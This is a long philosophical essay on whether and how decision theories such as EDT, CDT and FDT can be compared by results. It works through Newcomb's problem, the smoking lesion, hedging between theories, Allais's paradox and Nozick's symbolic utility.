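*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates three questions that someone might mean by "What would happen if I chose this act?" They might be asking what to expect after learning that they chose it, what would change if something caused them to do it, or what else would be different if their decision procedure had produced it. These questions correspond roughly to EDT, CDT and FDT. Two people can agree about every physical effect of each act and every correlation but still disagree about which question matters, and more evidence about the situation won't settle that disagreement.

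The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has said that finding an agreed measure of performance may be "decision theory-complete". The term adapts one from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in it. He means that choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, since you can fairly easily find a plausible measure that favours each plausible theory.

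Results can still rule out some theories. A theory on which people should choose whatever they expect to be worst would fail on any sensible measure. In everyday choices, the three questions usually have the same answer, so we can judge someone's way of deciding by how things turn out for her. Judging by results becomes circular only where the answers differ, but those are the only cases in which EDT, CDT and FDT differ on what to choose.

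### Three measures and three winners

To see how much depends on the measure, suppose 1,000 people face Newcomb's problem. Half take one box and half take both, and the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99% of each group. Box B is then full for 495 of the 500 one-boxers and 5 of the 500 two-boxers.

An experimenter could *force the act*. She leaves the boxes as they are and makes all 1,000 people take one box, then works out what they would have won if she had made them take both. Box B is full for 500 of them, so they average $500,000 with one box and would have averaged $501,000 with both.

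She could also let people choose for themselves and *average the winnings of those who make each choice*. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

Or she could *fix the agents' make-up* before the predictor examines anyone, much as in Greene's method, by making all 1,000 people one-boxers or all of them two-boxers. If the predictor stays as accurate as before, the one-boxers again average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

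The last two measures agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion, where one condition causes both smoking and cancer:

| Measure | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Theory that gives this advice in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the act | Take both boxes | Smoke | CDT |
| Average over those who act so | Take one box | Abstain | EDT |
| Fix the agents' make-up | Take one box | Smoke | FDT |

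Each theory comes first by one of the measures. Supporters of FDT say that FDT agents do best, and by the measure in the last row they do. But a CDT agent who asks why she should use that measure needs a reason other than the FDT agents' winnings, because those only show who does best by that measure.

We also have to decide whose winnings to count. In an online discussion of Newcomb's problem, someone suggested a predictor that lets every two-boxer play but only 0.01% of one-boxers. If it never makes a mistake, one-boxers who play get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. But if we include the people it turns away, one-boxers average 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100, and two-boxers still average $1,000. One commenter took this as a reason to two-box even after being invited to play, although everyone in that position who takes one box gets the million.

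*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes an objective measure for comparing decision theories. EDT evaluates an act a by E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that an agent does a, and CDT evaluates it by E(U(a)), the expected utility if something makes her do a. Both quantities compare acts. To compare theories, the paper uses a hypothetical policy-maker who can influence how a whole population decides, for example through education, and must choose which theory to promote. She evaluates each theory d by E(U(d)), the expected utility if she set everyone's decision theory to d.

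This is a sensible measure for someone in her position, and the paper acknowledges that the right measure depends on the perspective we take. But someone choosing between one box and two is not setting education policy. The same ambiguity also arises when we evaluate theories, because we could instead use E(U | D = d), the expected utility among people who in fact hold theory d. The two measures give different results in Greene's case of the predictor who studied an agent's parents, where one-boxers are richer but teaching an adult to one-box costs that adult $1,000. An official would reasonably care about the effects of her teaching, but she would then be evaluating theories by a causal standard, and EDT agents could object to that standard just as they object to CDT.

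*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a recipe for constructing a problem case against any decision theory, which could be taken to show that no theory is safe from being outperformed. In a simple illustration, a predictor pays a prize to anyone it expects to reject the advice of some chosen theory.

A natural response is that followers of different theories don't face the same problem in such a case, because the prize is there only for some of them. Skalse considers a response of this kind, which depends on when two decision problems count as equivalent. He notes that it would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem. If agents face the same problem only when their boxes have the same contents, most one-boxers and most two-boxers face different problems, and we can't use their winnings to compare their theories. If agents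 can face the same problem even when the contents differ, we need another reason to exclude cases designed to make our favourite theory do badly.

### Eight things "better" could mean

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post also published on LessWrong, multiplies the measures further. It starts from the natural idea that one theory is better than another if its advice leads to better outcomes for the agent, and lists eight ways to make this precise. Here X and Y are any two theories:

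| | X is better than Y if ... |
|---|---|
| 1 | a miracle that made the agent act as X recommends, at the moment of choice, would do her more good than one that made her act as Y recommends |
| 2 | actual agents who more often do what X recommends do better |
| 3 | actual agents who adopt or apply X do better |
| 4 | a miracle when the agent was made would do her more good if it led to acts that fit X |
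| 5 | the same miracle would do her more good if it led her to apply X |
| 6 | agents whose make-up inclines them to adopt X, once they consider it, do better |
| 7 | programmers who write agents that prefer the act X recommends produce agents that do better |
| 8 | programmers who themselves accept X produce agents that do better |

The first reading favours CDT in Newcomb's problem. The predictor based its forecast on the agent's make-up, so if a miracle overrides her make-up at the last moment, the forecast may be wrong, and she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The second reading favours EDT, more or less by definition. We can separate the other readings by imagining demons who punish people for applying a theory, or because their programmer accepted it.

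The post explains why our intuitions fail to pick out one of these readings. Suppose you have fallen off the Empire State Building and are passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" recommends that you float gently to the ground. You would be better off if you floated, but this doesn't support the theory, because you can't choose to float. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, you can't do anything except what it forecast. We have to treat taking one box and taking both as open to you, while also assuming that only one of them is.

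A commenter replied that anyone who does have the option of floating should take it, and that a theory isn't defective for covering options we will never have. The reply seems right about floating, but it leaves open what to hold fixed when we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, and therefore which of the eight readings to choose.

### Who is making the choice

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on who the agent is. Sylvester Kollin argues that supporters of FDT and CDT don't, and that this undermines direct comparisons of how well the two theories perform.

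He uses a scheme suggested by Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, which sorts decision theories by three questions. Does the agent evaluate acts by what they would cause or by what they are evidence for? Does she judge from her present beliefs or from those she had before learning her situation? Is she a particular physical thing or an algorithm that many things may run? On this scheme, FDT is an updateless version of CDT for an agent who regards herself as an algorithm.

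A selfish agent arrested with her clone confesses if she follows CDT. If she follows FDT, she stays silent, because she and the clone run the same algorithm and will do the same thing. Kollin thinks the two theories differ here only in whether "you" includes the person in the other cell. Updatelessness doesn't explain the difference, since neither prisoner has learned anything she would need to set aside.

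To show why good results don't support the wider idea of "you", he invents *genetic decision theory*. Its followers believe that an agent is a set of genes, so identical twins are one agent and must choose alike. By their own account, they do better than CDT agents when arrested with an identical twin, because they stay silent and get one year instead of five. Nobody would accept this as evidence that people are sets of genes. Kollin compares two hedonistic utilitarians who differ only about which animals are conscious. They recommend different acts, but we learn nothing about ethics from the difference.

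Commenters objected that genetic decision theory is mistaken in a way we can check. Twins often choose differently, and a follower of the theory whose twin confesses will go to prison for ten years. So perhaps we can test ideas about who the agent is, and CDT agents fail the test when they ignore copies of themselves. Kollin agreed that the genetic view is bad, but replied that the problem is its inaccuracy about what the twin will do, and that we can compare views for accuracy directly without scoring decision theories. A CDT agent need not be wrong about her clone either, since she can know that it will do as she does and still deny that this gives her a reason to stay silent.

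Another commenter suggested a tournament in which agents with different theories repeatedly meet predictors, police who want to frame them and drivers who might rescue them. The result depends on the mix of problems. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a coin. It asks you for a small sum if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, it pays you a large sum if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Kollin pointed out that FDT agents will come out ahead in a tournament with many such games, and behind in one with many cases like Schwarz's Procreation. The organiser must decide how often each problem occurs and whether to count people who were never born.

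Kollin's point also complicates the comparison with EDT. An EDT agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm might smoke in the smoking lesion case. If she smokes because her decision theory recommends it, she is not a typical smoker, and the statistics about typical smokers may not apply to her. So some of FDT's apparent advantage over EDT in this case may come from a different idea of who the agent is.

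*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies a similar thought to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent's thoughts. From the inside, she can't tell whether she is the person at the boxes or the simulation. Say she thinks these are equally likely, and cares only about how much the person at the boxes wins. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is the person, it costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

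0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This is a causal calculation, so CDT agents take one box too. For them, the benefit stays the same however closely the person's choice matches the simulation's, while for EDT agents it shrinks as the match gets weaker. Since both take one box, this version of the case can't show which theory is better. The paper also makes the stronger claim that very accurate prediction is conceivable only through simulation. If so, many people's inclination to one-box when the predictor is nearly perfect is no evidence for EDT over CDT. Someone who thinks a brain scan could reveal a person's choice without reproducing her thoughts will reject the paper's claim about prediction.

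### Other meanings of winning

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* that this difficulty affects beliefs and choices of every kind, not only cases with predictors and clones. They define a *pragmatic principle* as one that tells an agent to use whatever procedure performs well in some stated sense. Avoiding sure loss is one such principle, and many procedures satisfy it. The paper considers three others.

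The first is long-run convergence. Imagine a gambler with several slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. Mathematicians can prove that some rules for trying the machines and favouring those that have paid best will, over enough plays, earn her almost as much on average as if she had known the best machine from the start.

These results assume that the gambler sees what she wins and can always play again. Clifton and DiGiovanni want guidance about the very long-term future, where we see at most rough indicators of what we care about and one mistake could be permanent. A guarantee about infinitely many tries doesn't help an agent who gets only one. Even in repeated Newcomb problems, a long record wouldn't settle much, because both sides already expected one-boxers to win more money.

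Past success, which people often cite to defend a rule of thumb, supports using the rule now only if whatever made it work before still applies. Following your gut, for example, may be a good way to judge someone's character but a bad way to pick shares. Related mathematical results, known as "no free lunch" theorems, show that a method's future performance depends on which problems come up, however well it did before.

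We also need a justification for believing that the same mechanism is still at work. If we say that our way of forming such beliefs has worked in the past, we have the same problem again. Clifton and DiGiovanni quote Yudkowsky's example of a rule that Occam's razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. On that date, the rule fitted all past experience as well as the ordinary razor did. We reject it because it is needlessly complicated, so we are already relying on the razor.

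According to the remaining principle, fit with intuition, a method of choosing must be wrong if it recommends something that seems clearly mistaken. Clifton and DiGiovanni find it puzzling that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would accept this principle. An intuition may be evidence about an act's consequences, but someone who rejects a method just because she dislikes its advice is no longer judging it by consequences.

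They conclude that at some point we must accept *non-pragmatic principles*, which we hold on their merits and not for their results. Besides Occam's razor, they mention the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour one. Once we accept enough principles like these, "doing well" has a definite meaning, which depends on the principles we accepted. It could mean, for example, maximizing expected utility given one's evidence and a starting preference for simple hypotheses.

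Some readers of the post doubted that anyone held the view it argued against. One knew of nobody who thought that avoiding dominated strategies was enough to guide action. The authors replied that arguments from sure loss are common, and conceded that they should have cited more of them. Another reader thought "winning" was loose enough to include taking advice and fitting the evidence, so we might never need to look beyond it. The authors replied that this looseness was part of their complaint, and that each time they made the word precise, it gave too little guidance.

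A more interesting objection was that a choice can affect whether the situation that calls for it ever arises. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who would take both boxes will probably never see a full one. The objector thought "winning" was a useful idea here because it directs attention to which situations are real. This describes well how an FDT agent reasons. But a CDT agent looking at a full box will say that her situation is already real, and the objection gives her no further reason to change her mind.

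### Which intuitions should count

If results can't decide between decision theories, it may seem obvious that we should instead choose the theory that agrees with as many of our intuitions about cases as possible. Most people feel strongly that Susan should smoke, and many feel as strongly that one should stay silent when arrested with a clone.

In a later post, DiGiovanni argues that this gets justification backwards. He imagines a clever friend who spent the weekend at a casino playing a dice game whose odds he couldn't work out. The friend says he gives a high probability to winning because it seemed obvious that he should play. We would expect him to estimate the probabilities first and then use them to decide whether to play.

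DiGiovanni says that a verdict such as "I should stay silent" is a claim that the reasons for staying silent are decisive. It can't add to those reasons, so it has no justifying force of its own. An intuition about a reason is different, because a reason may be compelling without further justification. His example is the principle that you should prefer A to B if A is certain to have better consequences.

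On this view, verdicts are useful mainly for finding the reasons behind them. DiGiovanni traces the feeling that Susan should smoke to the thought that choosing isn't a way of arranging to receive good news. He traces the feeling that one should stay silent to the thought that the clone is logically guaranteed to do the same. But relying on that guarantee looks a lot like arranging to receive good news, so someone who holds both verdicts has to reconcile the reasons behind them.

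FDT seems to let her keep both, since if she is an algorithm, she determines what the clone does. DiGiovanni accepts that there may be good independent arguments for thinking of oneself as an algorithm, but he objects to adopting the idea only because it yields the verdict one wanted. He prefers the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's approach. Spohn argued in 2012 that even CDT recommends one-boxing. He thinks that when you deliberate in front of the boxes, you discover a commitment you had all along that influenced the prediction. Whether or not that is plausible, Spohn argues for it as a description of the situation and derives the advice to one-box from it.

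DiGiovanni disputes the idea that a strong verdict is at least evidence of good reasons a person hasn't found yet. He says we trust people's hunches because they have had feedback on many past cases, or because someone has checked how often their hunches are right. A chess player (not DiGiovanni's example) has had feedback on thousands of games. Nobody has a comparable record of intuitions about clones and predictors that later reasoning confirmed.

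DiGiovanni's case is strongest against people who adjust their beliefs about what they are to fit a verdict. His approach is weaker as a general method, because people also disagree about which reasons are compelling. Followers of CDT find it obvious that choosing is about making a difference to what happens, while followers of EDT find it just as obvious that they should do what they expect to go best. Under his method they would argue about these claims directly, and they might still disagree.

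### Hedging between theories

A person who reaches this point may be unsure which decision theory is correct. Perhaps she can handle this as she handles uncertainty about eggs and horses, by giving each theory a probability and seeing which act does best overall. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that if she cares about other people, this will often lead her to act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

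Suppose the boxes contain doses of a life-saving medicine. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a perfect predictor expected her to take only box B, and is empty otherwise. She is 99% confident in CDT, which says that taking both boxes is better by one dose. EDT says that taking one box is better by nine, since one-boxers get ten doses and two-boxers get one. She weights each difference by her confidence in the theory:

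For taking both boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

For taking one box: 0.01 × 9 = 0.09

So she takes both. Now suppose that 1,000 people, including her, face separate copies of this problem, and that they all reason so similarly that they will choose alike. She wants all their patients to live. Her choice still affects only her own boxes, so by CDT's standard she still gains one dose by taking both. But her taking one box is now evidence that all 1,000 people will, and by EDT's standard the difference is 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 doses:

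For taking both boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

For taking one box: 0.01 × 9,000 = 90

She should therefore take one box. With these figures, taking one box is better whenever more than 11 people are choosing alike. If she cared only about her own medicine, the other people's doses would not affect her choice, and she would still take both boxes.

The argument needs a premise about hedging. In a talk also called *The Evidentialist's Wager*, Vallinder (2020) said that it is appropriate to follow the theory with much more at stake when your confidence in the two theories isn't very different. Without some limit on the difference in confidence, hedging can lead an agent to follow a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. If she gave EDT only one chance in a million but thought a billion people were choosing as she does, the simple sum above would still favor taking one box, by about 9,000 doses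 to 1.

The result also depends on how the other people's choices relate to hers. If for every person who chooses as she does there is another who does the opposite, the 9,000 doses disappear. Some critics call the first kind "good twins" and the second "evil twins", and the disagreement is partly about whether an infinite, uniform universe would contain equal numbers of each.

A different critic tried to stop the argument by giving EDT a probability of zero, based on a case called *XOR Blackmail*. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A reliable predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 and explains that it sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: you have termites, or you will pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, since paying is proof that she has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. People who would pay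 have them as often as people who wouldn't, and also lose $1,000. The critic thought paying was so clearly wrong that EDT deserved no confidence at all, in which case no number of correlated people could give its advice any weight.

A commenter answered that one bad case would rule out every theory, unless we excluded unfair problems. The critic replied that XOR Blackmail is fair. The commenter also asked what made paying "wrong", and quoted Oesterheld on the lack of an agreed measure. The critic then accepted that he was relying on an intuition, though a very strong one. So a dispute about hedging between theories led back to the dispute about how to score them. The agent's 99% confidence in CDT can't have come from results alone either, because she would first have had to decide which results to count.

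Hedging is one rule for choosing, but she could instead follow the theory she thinks most likely to be correct. At 99% confidence in CDT, she would then take both boxes no matter how many people were choosing alike. If she is unsure which rule to use, she needs another rule to choose between them, and she may be unsure about that one too. Bales's utilitarian faced a similar regress when he tried to calculate whether to calculate. The reading list in EA Forum's *Decision-theoretic uncertainty* includes a 2014 paper by Andrew Sepielli on not knowing what to do when you don't know what to do.

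The agent doesn't always need a further rule to choose between rules, because sometimes every rule she takes seriously recommends the same act. With one person and one set of boxes, hedging and following her favourite theory both recommend taking both boxes. When the rules disagree, she eventually has to act on one without using a further rule to choose it. Its good results can't be her whole reason for acting on it, because the rules differ about what counts as a good result.

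### Whether the stopping point is arbitrary

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is best until we say exactly what we want from one, and that once we do, the best one follows. On this view, arguing about EDT and CDT is like arguing about programming languages, which people choose according to the job. The post offers this as a strong initial case, not a proof.

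One commenter preferred a comparison with chemistry. Before people knew about elements and molecules, cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each classified materials in their own way, and it might have seemed that no way was best. Then chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful than any before it. Decision theory has already had successes, such as probability theory and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so more may follow. Another commenter replied that the comparison fits only if we want decision theories for some purpose, such as building useful agents. Most people who argue about EDT seem to think they are arguing about what is rational, whatever anyone's purpose.

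The chemists' success is also an imperfect precedent. Alchemists and chemists could agree that a metal had dissolved, whereas EDT and CDT agents already agree about everything they could observe in front of the boxes, so better predictions would not settle their dispute. A new theory might still persuade both sides by explaining why each found its own comparison natural.

Still, the lack of a neutral score doesn't show that there is no correct decision theory. We can't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true without relying on some such preference, yet few people conclude that the rule about October 2007 was as reasonable as the ordinary Occam's razor. Perhaps they should, but they would need a further argument, because being unable to test a view without assuming it doesn't imply that there is no right answer.

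People can still have reasons for choosing one decision theory over another. Clifton and DiGiovanni say that in some sense anything probably goes, but they compare the situation to ethics. Someone who cares only about her neighbours can still think about whether distance matters to her, and change her mind. Similarly, someone who is sure that she should smoke and should stay silent can discover that her reasons conflict. She might realise that she was picturing the predictor as reaching back in time, or that her view about the clone depended on a belief about personal identity that she rejects elsewhere. Such discoveries give her reason to revise her view, even if no fact outside her own commitments makes one theory correct.

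The opposite mistake would be to treat a basic principle as true just because it is appealing. Supporters of EDT and CDT have thought hard for decades, and each side still finds its own principle compelling. If one side is objectively right, the other has felt equally sure of something false, so finding a principle compelling is poor evidence that it is objectively true.

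## Decision rules as part of what an agent values

People who find EDT or CDT compelling often seem attached to it the way others are attached to honesty. Perhaps holding a decision theory just means caring about certain things. If so, we should be able to redescribe two agents who follow different rules as agents who follow the same rule but want different things. The best test case is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, because philosophers have worked out both descriptions in detail.

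### Allais's two choices

Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You make two separate choices between ways of being paid:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| First choice: gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Second choice: smaller prize | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Second choice: larger prize | $0 | $5M | $0 |

In the first of two choices, you can have either $1M for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have either an 11% chance of $1M or a 10% chance of $5M. Many people take the certain $1M in the first choice and the chance of $5M in the second. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) explain in *What Is Risk Aversion?* that these people think removing a 1% risk of getting nothing matters more than reducing a 90% risk to 89%.

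No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money makes this pattern fit expected utility theory. Within each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first 11 tickets can make a difference, and on those tickets the two choices are identical. Suppose $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.09, against 1 for the sure million. In the second, the chance at $5M is worth 0.20, against 0.11 for the chance at $1M. An expected utility maximizer with these utilities chooses the option with the $5M prize both times.

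Buchak defends a more permissive rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*. You start with the worst outcome an option could have. Then you add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on your chance of doing at least that well. A *risk function*, r, turns the chance into the weight. If r(p) = p, the rule gives the same answers as expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, so you care more about what an option guarantees. With this second function and the same utilities as before:

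Sure million: 1

Gamble: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

Smaller prize: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

Larger prize: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The 0.99 is the chance of getting at least $1M, and the 0.10 is the chance of getting a further $4M. The sure million now ranks above the gamble, and the larger prize still ranks above the smaller one, which matches many people's preferences.

But we can get the same pattern without changing the rule. Suppose you would be miserable if you turned down a sure million and ended up with nothing. Then "nothing after refusing a sure million" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". Give it a utility of −10. By ordinary expected utility, the gamble is worth 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99, so you should take the sure million. In the second choice you never had a sure million to refuse, so those figures stay at 0.11 and 0.20. (Any utility below −9 would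 do.)

Two people can make the same two choices for different reasons. One doesn't care how she came to be poor, but she combines chances and prizes cautiously. The other combines them in the orthodox way and dreads a particular disappointment. An observer who saw only these two choices couldn't tell which reason each person had.

Further choices might distinguish the two people. Suppose they will both forget the offer before the draw. If the second person dreaded only the feeling of having thrown away a million, she has nothing to dread and should gamble, since 1.09 is more than 1. The first person should still take the sure million. The test fails if the second person minds having been reckless, whether or not she remembers it. In that case her value is much closer to the first person's rule, and it is less clear how the two differ.

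### Whether caution is a desire

A theory that is meant to explain or guide choices should be able to distinguish between different states of mind that lead to the same choice. Many economists treat utilities as a way of summarizing choices, with no claim about what goes on in anyone's head, which can make such differences seem unimportant. Stefánsson and Bradley think we need more than a summary. They retell a story by Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none, and a decision analyst tells him that he is averse to risk. The gambler says this is nonsense. He has trained himself to be indifferent to risk, but second and third copies are almost worthless to him. Another person might refuse the same swap because she hates gambling.

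Buchak and her critics disagree about what kind of state a dislike of risk is. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak held that the risk function describes how an agent goes about realizing her aims when she can't be sure of realizing all of them. She distinguished this from beliefs, which are about how the world is, and desires, which are about how we would like it to be. On Buchak's account, two people who value every sum of money alike and agree about the odds can both be rational even if one would pay $5 for an even chance of $10 and the other only $3. She regards the rule that connects beliefs and desires to preferences as partly up to the agent, like the agent's probabilities and utilities.

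Stefánsson and Bradley accept that caution isn't a belief, but they can't see why it isn't a desire. If desires are attitudes that we try to make the world fit, a cautious person's attitude to risk seems to qualify. She hedges her bets and turns down gambles because she wants to live in a world where she is sure of having something. She wants her chances arranged in a certain way, much as she wants other things.

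They therefore extend Jeffrey's decision theory so that an agent can value chances as well as prizes. Someone who values each dollar equally may value a 50% chance of $100 at less than $50 because she doesn't much like having a mere chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory excludes this, because it requires a 50% chance of a prize to have exactly half the value of the prize. An agent who meets this requirement cares about chances only as a means to prizes. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that the requirement restricts what a person may value and can't be a mere condition of consistency. The mother who wanted to toss a coin for the treat also violates it.

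Their account also explains how a gambler can play for the highest average winnings in a casino but take no risks with his health. If attitudes to risk are desires about the chances of outcomes, we should expect them to depend on which outcomes are at stake.

The two accounts also differ about bets on two coins. You know that the first coin is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. A bet on either coin pays $10 for heads. You think heads is equally likely with each, so Buchak's formula gives the bets the same value, but many people would rather bet on the fair coin. Stefánsson and Bradley can explain this preference. Suppose that being certain of the $10 has a value of 1 for you, having no chance of it has a value of 0, and having a 50% chance has a value of 0.6. The bet on the fair coin definitely gives you a 50% chance, so it is worth 0.6. The bet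 on the second coin is equally likely to give you certainty or no chance, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Some philosophers think a preference for the fair coin is irrational, and they will see it as an advantage of Buchak's rule that it doesn't allow this preference.

Neither account has won general acceptance. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, say that expected utility theory forbids some reasonable preferences, but that no existing theory, including Buchak's, handles risk adequately. Still, Stefánsson and Bradley have shown that we can move at least part of a decision rule into an agent's values, though they haven't moved all of it. We had to use Jeffrey's formula to average over the two possibilities and find that the bet on the two-sided coin was worth 0.5, and that formula is not one of the things the agent wants.

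### Which differences may count

The utility of −10 fitted Allais's pattern easily, and a trick like this can fit any pattern. Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home to visiting Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because he doesn't want to be a coward. These preferences are circular unless we treat staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as different options. He then has four options, and his stated preferences among them are not circular.

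Maurice seems perfectly sensible, so it would be odd to forbid this. But, as with the betting tickets, we need a limit, or no one will ever count as inconsistent. Buchak compares three proposals for where to stop:

| Proposed by | Two outcomes count as different if and only if |
|---|---|
| John Broome | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other |
| James Dreier | the agent does in fact prefer one to the other |
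| Philip Pettit | they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid |

By Broome's test, someone who takes the sure million in Allais's first choice may use the −10 only if it is reasonable to mind ending up with nothing when she could have had a million for certain. Dreier requires only that she does mind. This fits the idea that rationality doesn't determine our ends, but it is hard to check. She can never choose between "nothing after refusing a sure million" and "nothing after refusing a small chance of a million", because the two outcomes require her to have had different offers. Broome calls such preferences *non-practical*. We would have to ask her about them or infer them from what else we know about her. If the theorist may simply fill them in, the theory again fits everyone.

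Both tests have drawbacks. According to Buchak's 2009 review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez objects that to apply Broome's test, we must already know which preferences are rational, which is what we wanted to learn from decision theory. This objection is strong against someone who thinks that decision theory is the whole of rationality. Broome can reply that it was never meant to be, and that reasons for minding things come from outside it.

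Dreier's test may count too many outcomes as distinct. The same review describes a surgeon operating on a patient who is also a vicious murderer. The surgeon is pleased by the thought "the patient lives" and dismayed by "the murderer lives". Because he prefers one to the other, Dreier's test, taken literally, treats them as two outcomes, even though both thoughts describe the same event. Broome's test treats them as one, since they don't differ in any way that could give the surgeon a reason to prefer one.

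Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, makes a related point with a definition he calls silly. Suppose "preferring" A to B just means expecting more money from A. Then everyone's preferences are transitive and independent, because expected amounts of money are. It also follows that people who buy insurance "prefer" to be uninsured, since insurers charge more on average than they pay out. The definition guarantees that preferences satisfy the axioms, but it removes the connection between preferring something and having reason to choose it.

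The same danger arises when we try to turn a decision theory into a value. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT takes one box, and so does an agent who follows CDT but gets satisfaction worth $5,000 from leaving the other box behind. If a coin toss instead decides whether box B is filled, the EDT agent takes both boxes, because her choice is no longer evidence of what is in box B. The CDT agent still takes one, because she values the satisfaction more than the extra $1,000. They also choose differently if the predictor is 99% accurate and the transparent box holds $900,000. The CDT agent then takes both boxes, while the EDT agent takes only box B, since she expects $990,000 from one box and $910,000 from both.

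We could make the CDT agent choose as the EDT agent does in every case by letting the satisfaction she gets from one-boxing vary with the predictor's accuracy and the sums in the boxes. But to specify that satisfaction, we would have to work out what EDT recommends in each case and add enough to make her choose it, so we would still be using EDT. An attachment to one-boxing is a real value when we can describe it without relying on EDT, the theory it is meant to replace.

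### Caring about how one decides

People care about some features of how they decide. A reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* described buying a used sedan for $10,000 on Monday, swapping it for a motorcycle on Tuesday and that for a sports car on Wednesday, paying $5 for each swap, and selling the sports car for $9,995 on Thursday. This looks like a money pump because it costs him $15, but he got to drive three vehicles. The reader suggested that people can similarly value the riskiness of their decisions or the simplicity of their method, and that the best theory might therefore vary from person to person.

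Nozick gave the most developed account of this kind in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where he returned to Newcomb's problem with the idea of *symbolic utility*. An act can stand for something a person cares about, and it then takes on some of that thing's value. Someone on a diet may treat refusing one biscuit as standing for all the refusals to come. A prisoner may stay silent partly because silence stands for being a cooperative person, even if it brings about nothing good.

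Symbolic utility is not a special kind of pleasure. Nozick thought of it as a third way for an act to be connected with things of value. An act can cause a good thing, it can be evidence of a good thing, or it can symbolize one. He proposed that we choose the act with the highest *decision value*, which is a weighted sum of all three:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU(A) is the act's expected utility under CDT, EEU(A) is its expected utility under EDT, and SU(A) is its symbolic utility. The weights represent how much influence the agent gives each.

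Part of Nozick's evidence was that people change their minds about Newcomb's problem when the sum in the transparent box changes. Few people will risk a million for the sake of an extra $1, and few will leave $900,000 behind. His formula explains this well. Take an agent who gives CDT a weight of 0.9, EDT a weight of 0.1, and symbolic utility no weight:

| Sum in the transparent box | In favour of both boxes | In favour of one box | Choice |
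|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 | 0.1 × $979,000 = $97,900 | One box |
| $900,000 | 0.9 × $900,000 = $810,000 | 0.1 × $80,000 = $8,000 | Both boxes |

Although this resembles hedging between theories, Nozick regarded the weights as more than a measure of doubt. He thought causal and evidential reasons might both be legitimate, so that even someone with no doubts left should give weight to both.

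Symbolic utility matters most when the agent can see that both boxes are full. According to both CDT and EDT, she then gains $1,000 by taking both. Suppose the two theories have a combined weight of 0.9 and symbolic utility has a weight of 0.1. The weighted advantage of taking both is 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. She will leave the $1,000 if doing so symbolizes something worth more than $9,000 to her, such as being a person whose plans can be relied on. This would be sensible even if she doesn't believe that it brings her money or tells her anything new about what is in the boxes.

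It doesn't follow that UDT is correct, or even that she accepts it. Someone else could feel that leaving the $1,000 symbolizes a foolish submission to the predictor, and by the same formula that person should take it. If one-boxing depends on what the act symbolizes to the agent, these two people don't disagree about rationality, although most people who argue about the full boxes think they do.

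Nozick's formula also contains weights, which the agent doesn't choose for their symbolic or any other utility. She might consider whether different weights would be better, but she has to use her current ones to calculate the decision value of changing them.

### Whether a whole theory can be a value

So an agent can value much of what we might have called her decision rule, including caution, steadiness and keeping to a plan. The most ambitious version of this idea is that her whole decision theory is a terminal value, with no separate rule outside her values.

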